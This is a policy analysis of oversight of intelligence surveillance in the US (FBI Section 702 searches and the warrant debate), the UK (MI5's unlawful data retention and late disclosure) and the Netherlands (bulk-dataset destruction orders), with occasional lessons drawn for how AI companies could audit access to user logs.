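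In the year from April 2024, 98.66% of the FBI's identified searches for US persons complied with every rule and 99.3% met the three-part standard, so about half of the failures were procedural. If the same rate held in 2025, the FBI ran roughly 100 improper searches of such people that year.

Earlier error rates are less reliable because they came from samples that mixed searches for Americans with searches for foreigners. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court listed those rates as 1.8% in the samples it discussed in April 2023, 4.2% in April 2024, 1.1% in September 2024, and 0.9% in March 2025. One office can distort such figures; in the latest sample, a single field division accounted for 46 of the 171 errors. Still, the error rate seems to have roughly halved between 2023 and 2025, while the number of searches for Americans fell by 87%. The reforms therefore prevented far more improper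 searches for Americans by reducing the number of searches than by lowering the error rate.

The high compliance rate also depends on agents labelling their searches correctly. If an agent records a search for an American as a search for a foreigner, the approval rule and the universal audit don't cover it, and reviewers will find it only if it is in a sample they check. In December 2024 the government reported 2,275 searches for US persons in the latest quarter, and another 56 that staff had wrongly recorded as not involving a US person. The court said the FBI still needed to improve its records. A government fact sheet, *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, gives a compliance rate of 98.9%, but that figure likewise covers only searches that the FBI had identified as involving US persons.

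### Useful searches that nobody ran

A fall in searches is an improvement only if the searches no longer being run were unnecessary. The 2024 law required the Justice Department's inspector general to examine this question, and the inspector general published *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025) that October. The review concluded that the FBI no longer seemed to be engaged in the widespread improper searching of a few years earlier. The inspector general would not say that the problems were "entirely in the past" because the review covered only one year, as Roll Call's *Watchdog finds fewer noncompliant FBI searches under Section 702* (2025) reported.

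Several FBI witnesses told the inspector general that colleagues were avoiding searches they ought to run, and that the bureau could miss a threat as a result. The Justice Department suggested three causes to PCLOB: agents have to fill in a long form, write a justification and wait for a lawyer; constant audits wear people down; and staff fear punishment for honest mistakes, even typing errors.

The government had raised the same fear in court in 2018, and the evidence for it is still mostly anecdotal. Neither the FBI nor the Justice Department had systematically analysed why searches fell. Figures from other agencies suggest that the need for searches had not disappeared. The NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center together used fewer than 4,000 US-person terms in 2023 and 7,845 in 2024, when the FBI's count fell by 90%. The government attributed most of the rise to the NSA's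 work on terrorist and cyber threats. The NSA already required prior approval, so approval alone does not seem to stop analysts from searching. The FBI's combination of approval, paperwork and discipline may deter them, or many of the FBI's earlier searches may have been pointless.

Auditors could sample closed investigations and check whether a permitted search would have found something that the agents missed. Audits of completed searches cannot show what agents missed by not searching.

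The Justice Department also heard that some agents were reading through Section 702 messages by hand to avoid running a search. PCLOB's staff called this potentially very inefficient. It may also be worse for privacy, because an agent who reads a target's whole mailbox sees messages involving everyone who corresponded with the target, while a narrow search would show only a few messages. An AI company that made log searches very burdensome could lead its investigators to do the same.

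The inspector general recommended that the FBI consider whether non-lawyer supervisors could approve some searches, perhaps starting with a pilot, and whether that would weaken the check. The recommendation was still open in February 2026.

Searches rose again in 2025, by 35% according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI queries of Americans’ data under FISA 702 rose 35% in 2025* (2026), which drew on an FBI letter to Congress. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) called the same change a slight increase. That description understates the rise, although the total remains far below that of 2023. Part of the increase may come from criminal cases in which prosecutors have to search for evidence they must disclose. The FBI ran 1,081 searches for evidence of a crime using US-person terms in 2025, counting repeats.

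The growth in searches for people in public life, from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025, is more troubling. The FBI told PCLOB that it had not formally studied the reason, but thought that operational need and greater familiarity with the rules were likely explanations. In a letter to colleagues, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, said that the FBI had refused to explain the increase, which he presented as evidence that the Trump administration was abusing the law (Wyden, 2026). The count alone doesn't show whether the searches were proper. A search for a politician might concern a foreign plot against him or an attempt to find damaging material about him. Auditors could tell the difference by reading the written reasons, which are not available to the public.

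### The filter that nobody counted

One of the FBI's main systems for storing surveillance data had included a "participants filter" since 2014. Suppose an agent had a good reason to search for the machine-parts dealer and got several thousand messages. The filter showed him a list of the people who had corresponded with the dealer and how many times each one appeared. He could click on the accountant and read her messages without a written reason or a supervisor's approval, and the system did not record that he had used the filter. If he had typed her address into the search box instead, he would have needed both, and two auditors would have checked his work.

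Justice Department reviewers noticed the filter during a visit to a field office in August 2024. They took until February 2025 to decide that clicking on a participant was legally a new search, with that person's account as the search term. The FBI switched the filter off that month. In March, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court noted that the Justice Department lacked the data to determine whether past uses had complied with the rules. Later in the year, the FBI brought the filter back in a form that records each use and displays the usual prompts.

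PCLOB's staff thought the harm to privacy was probably minimal. Except in rare cases, the filter showed only messages that the first search had already returned, so an agent with a valid reason for that search could have read them anyway. The Justice Department similarly reasoned that most uses, though not necessarily all, would have met the three-part standard. The inspector general reported that the department had found no sign of improper searches for Americans, people in public life or evidence of ordinary crime.

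The Brennan Center drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that because nobody counted or audited these searches, the true number of searches for Americans in 2024 is unknown and probably unknowable, and the high compliance figure "cannot be taken at face value". It called the practice a systemic violation of the 2024 law.

The Brennan Center is right about the numbers, because the 98.66% figure covers only recorded searches. For the same reason, the lack of evidence of abuse is weak reassurance. PCLOB's staff are right that the filter gave agents no new messages, but the rules for US persons are meant to control more than the number of messages an agent can open. The court explained that such searches usually serve an interest in a particular American who was never a target, and that they intrude further on her privacy after the collection. An agent who has several thousand of the dealer's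 messages may never notice the accountant, but the filter let him search those messages for information about her.

An AI company could easily build a similar feature into its tools by accident. An investigator might open a flagged cluster of conversations with proper approval and then sort it by account name, and the access log would show only that she had opened the cluster.

The same opinion described two other faults in FBI software that an approval rule could not have prevented. In the first, automatic alerts had marked stored items, and the deletion software could treat a marked item as one that a person had reviewed and keep it longer. The FBI could not tell which markings came from alerts. The court judged the harm from the latest alert to be small because it mostly marked empty items. The second, larger fault was a coding error in a November 2020 update that stopped the automatic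 deletion of emails and chats without attachments. As a result, the FBI improperly kept about 72 million items, some from Section 702 and some from other surveillance. AI companies that keep flagged conversations longer than other conversations depend on similar software to attach and read the flags correctly.

### A second ruling, still secret

The FISC judge who renewed the surveillance on 17 March 2026 also objected to tools that agencies had built to let analysts process messages, according to a New York Times report of 9 April recounted by The American Prospect (2026). The Brennan Center read the press reports to mean that the FBI had been using another filter like the one it had switched off, apparently with the Justice Department's approval, and that the NSA and the CIA had similar tools. The Daily Caller News Foundation, also relying on the Times, said the ruling bars the agencies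 from using such filters to examine the messages of particular people who contact foreigners.

If these accounts are accurate, the 2025 counts for all three agencies are also too low, and the Justice Department, after deciding that one filter ran searches, accepted another that did much the same thing. PCLOB's staff published their favourable assessment on 2 April, a week before the Times story. They had examined the procedures the court approved in 2025, and their public report does not discuss the new ruling.

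The opinion was still secret in early December 2026. Wyden, who has read it, says it describes "serious abuses" affecting Americans' rights. He gave the details in a classified letter that only senators and cleared staff can see. Laperruque's *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* (2026) accuses the administration of breaking the law by withholding the opinion. On 24 November, EPIC, a privacy group, sued for its release. Outsiders therefore have a detailed official account of how well the reforms worked up to 2025, but only second-hand reports of the ruling that might contradict it.

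### Auditors without much independence

The bodies that check the FBI have lost some of their independence. In 2020 the Attorney General told the bureau to set up a standalone Office of Internal Auditing. In 2025 the FBI moved the office into its Inspection Division. PCLOB's staff reported that the office's work and its staff of seven auditors had stayed the same, so the move may have changed little from day to day, but the auditors now answer to the assistant director of a larger division that has other duties. Justice Department lawyers conduct a separate audit, but they also belong to the executive branch and, if the press reports are right, they approved the second filter.

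PCLOB is also weaker. The full board authorised the 2026 review in December 2024, but it had lost its quorum by the time the staff finished, and it never voted on the findings. The report names only one member, Beth Williams. Agencies still gave the staff briefings and classified documents, so the report's facts are credible. Its judgements, such as the view that the filter did little harm, come from the staff and were not debated by board members who disagreed with each other.

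### Should a judge approve the searches?

A warrant requirement would make agents persuade a judge before they read an American's messages. Whether they need one became an issue in court in the case of Agron Hasbajrami, a permanent resident of the United States whom agents arrested in 2011. He pleaded guilty to attempting to support terrorists. The government did not reveal until he was in prison that some of its evidence was derived from Section 702 surveillance.

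The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) describes a federal appeals court's ruling that the government could collect an American's emails with a foreign target without a warrant. The court treated later searches of those emails as a separate matter under the Fourth Amendment, much as police who lawfully seize a phone still need a warrant to look through it. It sent the case back to the trial court to examine the searches.

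In early 2025 the trial court ruled that a search for a US person presumptively requires a warrant. The government invoked an exception for foreign intelligence, which applies when getting a warrant would obstruct urgent work. The judge rejected this because agents had run the searches over many months and the government could not explain how a warrant would have hindered them. The judge still allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed court-approved rules in good faith.

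No other federal court had reached that conclusion. The FISC held in 2024 that the searches needed no warrant, because it judges whether the programme as a whole, with all its safeguards, is reasonable. A second appeal in the Hasbajrami case was pending in March 2026.

Opponents of a warrant requirement say it would apply too early in an investigation. ODNI says agencies often search for an American as the first step in assessing a threat, when they may not yet have probable cause, the level of evidence a warrant requires. In the Russian hacking case, the people whose names went into those batches were possible victims, and an agent could hardly show probable cause that they had done something wrong. PCLOB's staff say that searches for US persons have helped to avert threats to life and infrastructure since 2023, although the public report contains few details that outsiders could check.

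Supporters of a warrant rule reply that it can make exceptions for emergencies, as the bill Wyden backs would. Wyden writes that in his years on the intelligence committee he has never heard a convincing national security argument against requiring warrants. The Brennan Center argues that the filter proved the FBI and the Justice Department cannot police themselves.

The Brennan Center wants a warrant required before agents read the results of a search, not before they run it. An agent could then find out whether the database holds anything about a person before going to a judge. This would greatly reduce the number of applications if most searches find nothing, or nothing worth opening. The FISC's figures suggest this may be so. Between September and November 2024, the FBI ran 348 searches solely for evidence of a crime, and staff opened the contents of messages after only 62 of them. Those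 searches may not be typical, though, because most served disclosure duties in court cases.

Experience with a narrower rule is discouraging. From 2018 the FBI needed a court order to read the results when it searched for an American in a criminal investigation unconnected with national security. By September 2023 it had never applied for one, though the government had reported a handful of cases in which it should have. A warrant rule alone would also not have fixed the problem with the filter, because the software did not detect that agents were searching. A judge can refuse a bad request, which is an advantage over review by an agent's own supervisor, but only if the system sends the request to the judge.

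The proposal would protect only Americans. The anoni.net community infers in *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* that agencies could keep searching for users outside the United States without a warrant.

### The lapse of the law

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, partly because of the warrant dispute. Congress had already moved the expiry date from April to June, and attempts at another short extension failed with opposition from both parties, according to Associated Press' *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (2026). President Trump had just chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to lead ODNI temporarily, and Sledge's *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (2026) reports that this choice caused Democratic support to collapse.

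In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore it, warning that delay would endanger lives. Their case for the programme's value is much stronger than the one the government made for the phone records. In 2025, 63% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information from the NSA. That figure supports collecting foreigners' messages, but it is weak evidence of how often the FBI needs to search them for Americans.

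Leading Democrats on the intelligence committees wanted to renew Section 702 before the new Congress took office in January. Some lawmakers hoped to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but more than 25 civil society groups wrote on 12 November to oppose doing so without a full debate. By 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it, and Section 702 was still lapsed at the start of December.

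The FISC's March order allows collection until 17 March 2027. If Congress has not passed new legislation by then, the government will generally need a separate court order for each foreign target. The Congressional Research Service thinks the government would probably also need individual orders to search messages it already holds for information about Americans, which is close to what supporters of a warrant requirement have been asking for.

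## MI5 and GCHQ: deletion duties and the data nobody tracked

A coding error, unrelated to how agents searched, made the FBI keep 72 million items too long. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had a similar problem, which a court later described in detail. From late 2014 to April 2019, MI5 unlawfully held data in a computer system where it had not consistently applied its own deletion rules. It did not fully know what the system contained, and it did not tell its overseers about the problem until February 2019.

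### Approval, reasons and deletion

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, whose bulk powers took effect in 2018, British intelligence agencies can intercept communications in bulk, collect records of who contacted whom, and hack equipment on a large scale. They can also hold bulk personal datasets, such as a passport register, in which most people are of no intelligence interest.

A minister must first decide that a bulk warrant is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, then reviews the decision and can refuse the warrant. Each warrant lists the "operational purposes" for which analysts may examine the material, but the list restricts them less than it could. The *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) notes that the agencies rely on the full range of purposes in the vast majority of their bulk warrants.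 The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which inspects the agencies, has been discussing with the government whether the purposes for bulk interception could be more specific.

Before selecting intercepted content to read, an analyst must write a statement of why reading it is necessary and proportionate. The UK government says IPCO reviews these decisions afterwards. IPCO's inspectors made 36 visits to the intelligence agencies and the Ministry of Defence in 2024. Those visits covered all the covert powers these bodies hold, so inspectors can read only a sample of the statements. At the FBI, by contrast, two reviewers check every identified search for a US person.

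The written rules on deletion are strict. Agencies must destroy every copy of intercepted material, including extracts and summaries, once they no longer have grounds to keep it, and "destroy" means making access impossible. Under the official code of practice, they should set a maximum retention period for each category of bulk data, normally no more than two years, and agree it with the commissioner. Software should delete the data automatically when the period ends, "so far as possible". A senior official in the agency can authorise keeping it longer.

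If an agency keeps material too long, it must notify the commissioner within ten working days. But the ten days start only when the agency's internal process has established that an error occurred, so if the agency never finishes investigating a suspected error, the ten days may never start.

### What the yearly figures show

Judicial commissioners considered 239 applications for bulk warrants in 2024 and refused one. The refusal rate understates their influence, because they also asked for clarification in 93 cases across all types of warrant. They approved most of those after the applicant supplied enough information or revised the application.

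The three intelligence agencies reported 333 errors that year, up from 222 in 2023. MI5's errors with bulk personal datasets rose from 43 to 113, which IPCO attributes to a stricter audit of the reasons staff recorded for examining them. Most of these errors were typing mistakes in a person's details or an identifier such as a phone number. Errors in bulk interception and bulk hacking at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, rose from 38 to 75 because of better reporting and internal reviews. The increases are fairly good evidence that earlier checks had missed many such errors.

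IPCO classifies an error as serious if it caused someone significant harm or prejudice. It classified none of the 2024 errors as serious, but identified four serious errors in its report for 2025, published in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026).

The 2025 report also describes a failure that reading analysts' statements would probably not have caught. GCHQ attributed phone numbers or online accounts to the wrong people, and innocent members of the public came under suspicion of terrorism (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*). On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, downloaded data from their devices and took their biometrics. GCHQ's method for finding unknown suspects was unreliable with one unusual internet application, a problem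 IPCO said the agency could not have foreseen. An analyst could have written a sincere and detailed reason for looking at one of these people, based on a false link. An AI company's investigators would have the same problem if a classifier wrongly linked an innocent customer to an attacker.

### A system MI5 did not fully understand

MI5 stored and analysed data obtained under warrants and other legal authorisations in a system that the judges, for security reasons, called only "the technology environment". In October 2010, an internal assessor provisionally approved the system for a restricted class of information, although there were no policies on how staff should use and manage it. The assessor rated this and other risks as high.

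An internal minute from November 2014 recorded that MI5's deletion policy was inconsistent, that staff did not apply it to much of the agency's data, and that MI5 was keeping a vast amount it did not need. MI5 had also failed to link some data to any searchable record, so a search for documents needed in a court case could miss them. An independent review later listed a failure to understand what data the environment held as one of the causes, and an undated internal paper compared much of that environment to the "wild west".

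The table compares what MI5 knew with what it told its overseers. It draws on the 2023 judgment in *Liberty and Privacy International v Security Service* by the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears complaints about surveillance.

| Date | Known inside MI5 | Told to the commissioner or the government |
|---|---|---|
| January 2016 | Data may be in "ungoverned spaces" | No report to the commissioner |
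| December 2016 | The risk of breaking the law on handling information is "red" | Home Secretary: the rating, without the system's name |
| March 2017 | MI5 cannot assure outsiders that it handles information lawfully | Home Secretary: the risk is still red, and MI5 is working on it |
| April–July 2018 | MI5 cannot report confidently on its compliance | Home Office: MI5 will be ready to comply fully with the new Act |
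| October 2018 | Systems are not handling data as the law requires | Home Office: the risk is now amber, so the commissioner need not know |
| January 2019 | A board committee decides to report the problem | Commissioner: work to implement the Act "has gone well so far" |
| February 2019 | | Commissioner and Home Secretary: MI5 has compliance problems in the environment |

The January 2019 letter is the hardest to excuse, because MI5's deputy head sent it a week after the committee had decided to inform the commissioner. In March, MI5 said it had not understood the issues well enough until late 2018. The tribunal wrote that the commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, clearly regarded this explanation as economical with the truth. But the tribunal found no evidence that any officer had tried to hide information, and called the delay a serious misjudgement by the management board.

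The way MI5 described the problem probably contributed to the delay. It recorded the problem in a register of corporate risks, which managers can reduce, accept or re-rate. The Home Office official responsible for overseeing MI5 understood a "red" risk to mean that the agency might break the law in future, even after reports had called the risk long-standing. He did not ask which legal duties were involved. According to minutes of a November 2018 meeting between MI5 and the Home Office, MI5's board had discussed whether it could accept more risk in this area. The tribunal found this proposal extraordinary and cited a Canadian judge who had criticised his country's intelligence service for treating plainly illegal activity as a "high legal risk" to weigh against operational benefits.

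Fulford acted quickly once he knew. His inspectors spent five days examining the environment in March 2019, and on 5 April he ruled that MI5 had held and handled data in "an undoubted unlawful manner". He warned that judicial commissioners would probably refuse future warrants unless MI5 could show that it would handle new material lawfully. By October his inspectors were satisfied with MI5's arrangements for complying with the Act, though MI5 had only begun to delete the old data.

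### What the tribunal held and refused

The campaign groups Liberty and Privacy International brought the case. MI5 conceded that it had broken the deletion rules since 2016, but the tribunal dated the serious failings from late 2014. It ruled that ministers had unlawfully issued warrants up to 5 April 2019 for material without adequate safeguards. It also found that MI5 should have told ministers about serious and long-standing breaches when it applied for warrants, and that the Home Secretary had acted irrationally by not asking how large the problem was. The government's statement to Parliament about the ruling, reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2023), dates the Home Secretaries' unlawful conduct from December 2016.

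The tribunal also found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour in an earlier case about bulk data by not disclosing how it had used some of that data. The tribunal ruled in a closed judgment on whether the failings extended to a second environment, or to the limits on access and copying, so the public does not know how far copies had spread.

The claimants asked the tribunal to cancel every unlawful warrant and order MI5 to destroy the data it had unlawfully obtained. The tribunal refused both requests and awarded no compensation. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion of it too long. It also found no evidence of harm to any individual, considered it impractical to identify the affected warrants, and accepted that the orders would badly damage national security. A Dutch regulator, by contrast, has ordered intelligence services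 to delete data.

The practical objection to deletion rewards poor record-keeping, because the less an agency knows about where its data came from, the harder it is for a court to order the deletion of the unlawful part. The lack of evidence of harm is also limited reassurance, since people whose data MI5 kept too long would not normally find out. Privacy International's *Landmark ruling exposes years of rule breaking by MI5* (2023) describes the case as involving the data of millions of people. The tribunal's public judgment mentions a "small proportion" but gives no number, so outsiders cannot compare the two descriptions.

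The two sides also disagreed about the law. Liberty and Privacy International argued that the safeguards were "paper restraints" because oversight depended on MI5 to report its own failures. The government replied that the commissioner had dealt with the problem effectively as soon as he heard of it. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal sided with the government and blamed MI5's failure to obey the law rather than the law's design. Fulford's response shows that a commissioner who can refuse warrants can do a great deal to correct a failure. It is much weaker evidence that he could have discovered one, and the claimants seem to be right on that point.

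### Why checks on searches missed it

An analyst's statement gives her reason for wanting to read an item, but it doesn't show whether MI5 should already have deleted it. Inspectors could find every statement convincing and still learn nothing about data held past its retention limit. Data that nobody selects for reading produces no statement at all. The checks on warrants had a similar gap, because applications only had to contain an assurance that MI5 would handle the material properly, and the people approving them relied on that assurance.

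Asking MI5 for a list did not work either. In August 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the commissioner who then oversaw interception asked the agencies how they stored and deleted intercepted material, "with particular reference to every generic database". MI5 replied with an overview. After an inspection that November, the commissioner told MI5 that some of its retention periods were too long and some of its deletion processes inadequate. But a year later, in the same month as the internal minute about unneeded data, another inspection found a good level of compliance. The tribunal accepted that MI5 had answered the 2013 request properly, because MI5 was not then aware of serious deletion failures across its systems.

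If so, MI5 could not have given the commissioner a reliable inventory because it did not have one. The 2019 inspectors found the problem by examining the environment itself, and after five days there they concluded that MI5 had clearly understood some of the risks by January 2018 at the latest. They had the advantage of knowing where to look, but an earlier inspection that checked where data was stored and how old it was could have found the same problem.

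AI companies could do much of this with software. A program could regularly scan every storage system for conversations past their deletion date and report any system missing from the inventory. It would have to cover the copies engineers make to investigate a fault or test a classifier, since these may sit outside the main usage log and its access controls. An auditor who reviewed only the access records for the main log would miss these copies, just as the checks on analysts' statements missed the unlawfully retained data at MI5.

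### The Strasbourg criteria

In May 2021, between Fulford's decision and the tribunal's ruling, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*. Campaign groups and journalists had challenged Britain's older bulk interception law after the Snowden leaks. They argued that bulk interception was neither necessary nor proportionate in principle, and that the law should at least require reasonable suspicion, a judge's prior approval, and later notice to the people affected. The government said it needed bulk interception to find threats it did not yet know about.

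The court took a middle position. It accepted that states may intercept in bulk and did not require suspicion or notice, since the purpose is often to find unknown people. But it held that the intrusion grows as an agency moves from gathering messages to applying search terms, reading the results, and keeping or sharing them. The law therefore needs "end-to-end safeguards". An agency must assess necessity and proportionality at each stage, an independent body must authorise the operation at the outset, and independent supervisors must check it during and after. The court said it would examine whether national law clearly defines:

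1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception;
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept a person's communications;
3. the procedure for granting authorisation;
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material;
5. the precautions for passing it to others;
6. the limits on how long interception and storage may last, and when the agency must erase the material;
7. how an independent authority supervises compliance, and its powers to deal with breaches;
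8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and its powers to deal with breaches.

The court found three defects in the British system. A minister, not an independent body, authorised the warrants. Warrant applications did not describe the categories of selectors, the search terms that agencies apply to intercepted traffic. Analysts could also use a selector linked to a particular person, such as an email address, without anyone else in the agency approving it first. For these selectors, the court wanted a recorded justification and a separate, objective check inside the agency, which is close to what the FBI later required for searches for Americans. It did not require a judge to approve every selector in advance, because agencies use so many and change them often.

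The court also found that the law did not adequately protect journalists' confidential material. It did not list the deletion rules among the defects, and as written they were fairly good. But the court was assessing the law as it stood in November 2017, and by then MI5 had been breaking its deletion duties for about three years. A court applying the sixth criterion can establish that a country has a clear rule on erasure, but someone still has to test whether the agencies' computers follow it.

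### What has changed

The 2016 Act had already dealt with the first defect by introducing judicial commissioners. From 2020, IPCO's inspections of bulk interception were due to examine selectors and search criteria in detail. But these inspections take place after the event and do not replace the prior internal approval the court asked for.

UK Parliament's *Proposal for a Draft Investigatory Powers Act 2016 (Remedial) Order 2023* examined the government's plan for responding to the court's ruling on journalistic material. The agencies now need IPCO's approval before selecting bulk material to identify journalists' confidential material or sources. The government added a procedure for urgent cases after IPCO and the agencies asked whether the draft needed one. It rejected a proposal that IPCO review all journalistic material the agencies retain from bulk interception, saying that a judicial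 commissioner already considers each decision to retain it.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 loosened some rules on bulk personal datasets. It created a separate regime for data in which people have little or no reasonable expectation of privacy, and judicial commissioners can approve whole categories of these datasets at once. A draft code suggested that using data to build machine learning models might be relevant to whether a dataset qualifies for this regime. IPCO agreed that this use is relevant but said it might point towards a higher expectation of privacy, depending on the model's purpose.

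The 2024 Act also regulates access to datasets that remain with outside organisations. Leaving the data there could reduce the number of copies an agency holds, but IPCO warned that it makes access hard to audit. The agencies do not want to leave a record on someone else's system of whom they are interested in, and in many cases an audit may be technically impossible.

MI5 adopted a compliance programme after 2019, and a reviewer reported in February 2021 that ministers could have more confidence in the agency's ability to find new risks early. MI5 was supposed to hold all its data lawfully by June 2020 but still had not finished the work that December. The tribunal found no evidence of further systemic failings in data handling after 2019. MI5's candour remains in doubt for other reasons. In July 2026 the government said it would tighten oversight of the agency after a report found that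 it had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, according to ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (2026).

The agencies have not solved the problem of tracking their data either. In 2023, IPCO asked MI5 and GCHQ to review their removable media, such as USB sticks and laptops. Both were missing a considerable number of devices that might hold material classified as high as top secret, although most were encrypted or needed a PIN. According to Martin's account of the 2025 report, GCHQ later estimated its losses "in the thousands". Some of the missing devices may contain data obtained under the 2016 Act, and the agencies cannot show that they deleted data on devices they cannot find.

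GCHQ describes this as a fault in its records rather than a loss of devices. It has reportedly audited everything it holds since then, but it is unclear whether the audit established how many devices are missing.

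## The Dutch services: data that must be judged relevant or destroyed

The British tribunal would not order MI5 to destroy the data it had unlawfully kept. In June 2022 a Dutch oversight body ordered the country's two intelligence services to destroy five large datasets, and by November they had destroyed most of the data. Dutch law required the services to destroy data by a deadline unless they had judged it relevant to an investigation.

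The two services are the AIVD, the general intelligence and security service, and the MIVD, its military counterpart. The Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, which took effect in May 2018, governs both. Before either service hacks a computer, a committee, the TIB, must confirm that the minister's permission is lawful. Another body, the CTIVD, reviews the services' conduct afterwards. In 2020 its oversight department could only recommend that the services destroy data, but its complaints department could order them to.

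### How the relevance rule works

Article 27 of the Act covers data from "special powers", such as hacking, phone taps and the use of agents. CTIVD's *Toezichtsrapport over het verzamelen van bulkdatasets met de hackbevoegdheid* (2020), a report on bulk data obtained by hacking, sets out the rules. The services must assess the data as soon as possible for relevance to the investigation that prompted the collection. They have 12 months, which they can extend once by six months. They must immediately destroy anything irrelevant to that investigation and to every other current one. When the time runs out, they must also destroy whatever they have not assessed. Relevant data falls under the looser Article 20, which lets the services keep it for as long as it has meaning for their purpose, with no final date.

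Suppose the AIVD hacks the email account of a suspected spy and copies 600 messages. An analyst reads them within two weeks, keeps 40 about meetings with a foreign diplomat, and destroys the other 560, including the suspect's letters to his sister. The rule protects the sister even if nobody reads the messages, because the service must then destroy all 600 after a year, or after 18 months if it used the extension.

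Suppose the service copies the records of five million customers from a foreign phone company. At ten seconds a record, one analyst would need nearly 14,000 hours, or about eight working years, to review them all. More analysts could finish sooner, but intelligence teams use such a dataset to look things up, such as the name behind a phone number, so whether a customer's record is relevant may depend on a number that turns up next month. CTIVD accepted that relevance can vary between investigations and from day to day, and that the services could hardly assess it in advance.

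CTIVD calls a collection like this a bulk dataset. Like Britain's bulk personal datasets, it mostly concerns people of no intelligence interest. In 2019 the TIB reported that it had refused to let the services take information about millions of one company's clients, according to DutchNews.nl's *Security service monitor rejects bulk hack request involving millions of names* (2019). The TIB thought the plan was disproportionate and inadequately justified.

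Bulk interception, such as tapping an internet cable, has its own stricter rules in Articles 48 to 50. They divide the work into interception, technical processing and analysis, and require separate TIB checks and distinct staff roles. The Act had no such rules for a customer database obtained by hacking, so the ordinary relevance rule applied to it.

### Declaring whole datasets relevant

In April 2019 the AIVD used the six-month extension for its bulk datasets, which gave it until 1 November 2019 to judge them relevant or destroy them. Before that date it reviewed how good the data was and how much its teams used it. The services then destroyed some datasets and removed parts of others, such as data from countries that did not matter to their investigations. They declared the remaining parts, and some entire datasets, relevant. Under their policy, such a declaration also covered data that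 a continuing operation would add later, which nobody had yet seen.

CTIVD called this a *kunstgreep*, a trick to keep the data longer. Most of a bulk dataset is by definition irrelevant, so declaring all of it relevant was unlawful. Removing a few countries' data did not help much, because what remained was still a bulk dataset. CTIVD also thought the services should have made those cuts straight after collection.

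The services kept the data in an "outer bin" open only to authorised staff, and intelligence teams needed internal permission to bring search results into an "inner bin". CTIVD judged these controls broadly sufficient, though it recommended improvements. Even with these controls, the services still held data about the phone company's customers that the law required them to destroy.

CTIVD had already ruled the practice unlawful in December 2019. It did not recommend destruction then because it recognised the data's operational value and wanted ministers to find a solution. They did not, and in its 2020 report CTIVD recommended that the services destroy the datasets immediately. The cabinet refused that September, maintaining that the relevance findings were lawful and that destroying the data would be irresponsible.

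### The case for keeping old data

The services argue that they often look for people they do not yet know about. A phone number that means nothing today might appear in a suspect's contacts in three years, and the old customer file could then be the quickest way to identify its owner. CTIVD agreed that bulk datasets can stay useful for years and are particularly valuable for finding unknown threats. An AI company could argue similarly for keeping old usage logs, because an attack method it discovers next year may already be visible in this year's conversations.

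The argument is reasonable, but it could justify keeping almost any dataset indefinitely, so it needs evidence about the particular data. Here the evidence was mixed. The Dutch government's *Toezichtsverslagen AIVD en MIVD* (2022), a letter to parliament, shows that the dispute originally concerned nine datasets. By June 2022, less than two years after the cabinet had called destruction irresponsible, the services had destroyed four because they no longer had a reason to keep them.

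The services also have trouble showing what the data contributes. CTIVD's *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026) recommended better tracking of which datasets support which facts in intelligence reports. This would help the services argue that they need a dataset, and help an overseer reject that argument when nobody has used the data.

### The order to destroy

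Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, complained to CTIVD in July 2021 that ministers had ignored the advice to destroy the data. CTIVD's complaints department considers whether the services behaved properly as well as lawfully. On 15 June 2022 it upheld the complaint and ordered the services to destroy the five remaining datasets.

In November 2020, ministers had introduced a temporary regulation that required periodic reviews of bulk datasets. According to CTIVD (2022), following this regulation could not make it lawful to keep the data beyond 18 months, and the services had carried out the reviews carelessly. Bits of Freedom pointed out that the military service began checking whether the data was still relevant only after the complaint arrived. Addie Stehouwer, who chaired the complaints department, said the services had kept "information which they know will never be relevant"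 (DutchNews.nl, *Security services ordered to destroy bulk data gleaned in hacks*, 2022).

The ministers announced the same day that they would obey. CTIVD's *De klacht van Bits of Freedom over het handelen van de AIVD* (2022), a letter sent that November, confirmed that the services had finished well before the deadline. They had kept the data on people and organisations under investigation and destroyed the rest, the great majority. The order did not require them to undo earlier uses of the data. CTIVD considered the process careful, but the method is a state secret, so outsiders cannot check how broadly the services defined the part they kept.

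So the services could sort the data after all, at least by separating known targets from everyone else. Doing so destroyed the information that might have revealed unknown suspects, which they most wanted to keep. The public documents do not show whether this harmed any investigation.

### What the temporary law changed

The ministers responded to the order by promising to change the law. A committee evaluating the Act had already recommended a new regime for bulk data in January 2021, as its most important recommendation, and CTIVD had said repeatedly that the relevance rule was hard to apply to such data. Parliament passed a temporary law, which took effect on 1 July 2024. It covers bulk datasets obtained with special powers, and the Dutch government explained when proposing it that this included datasets the services already held.

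| | Article 27 of the 2017 Act | Temporary law |
|---|---|---|
| What the services must justify | The relevance of the data to an investigation | The need to keep using the dataset |
| First limit | 12 months, extendable once to 18 | 18 months |
| Further extension | None for unassessed data | One year at a time, repeatedly, if the minister agrees |
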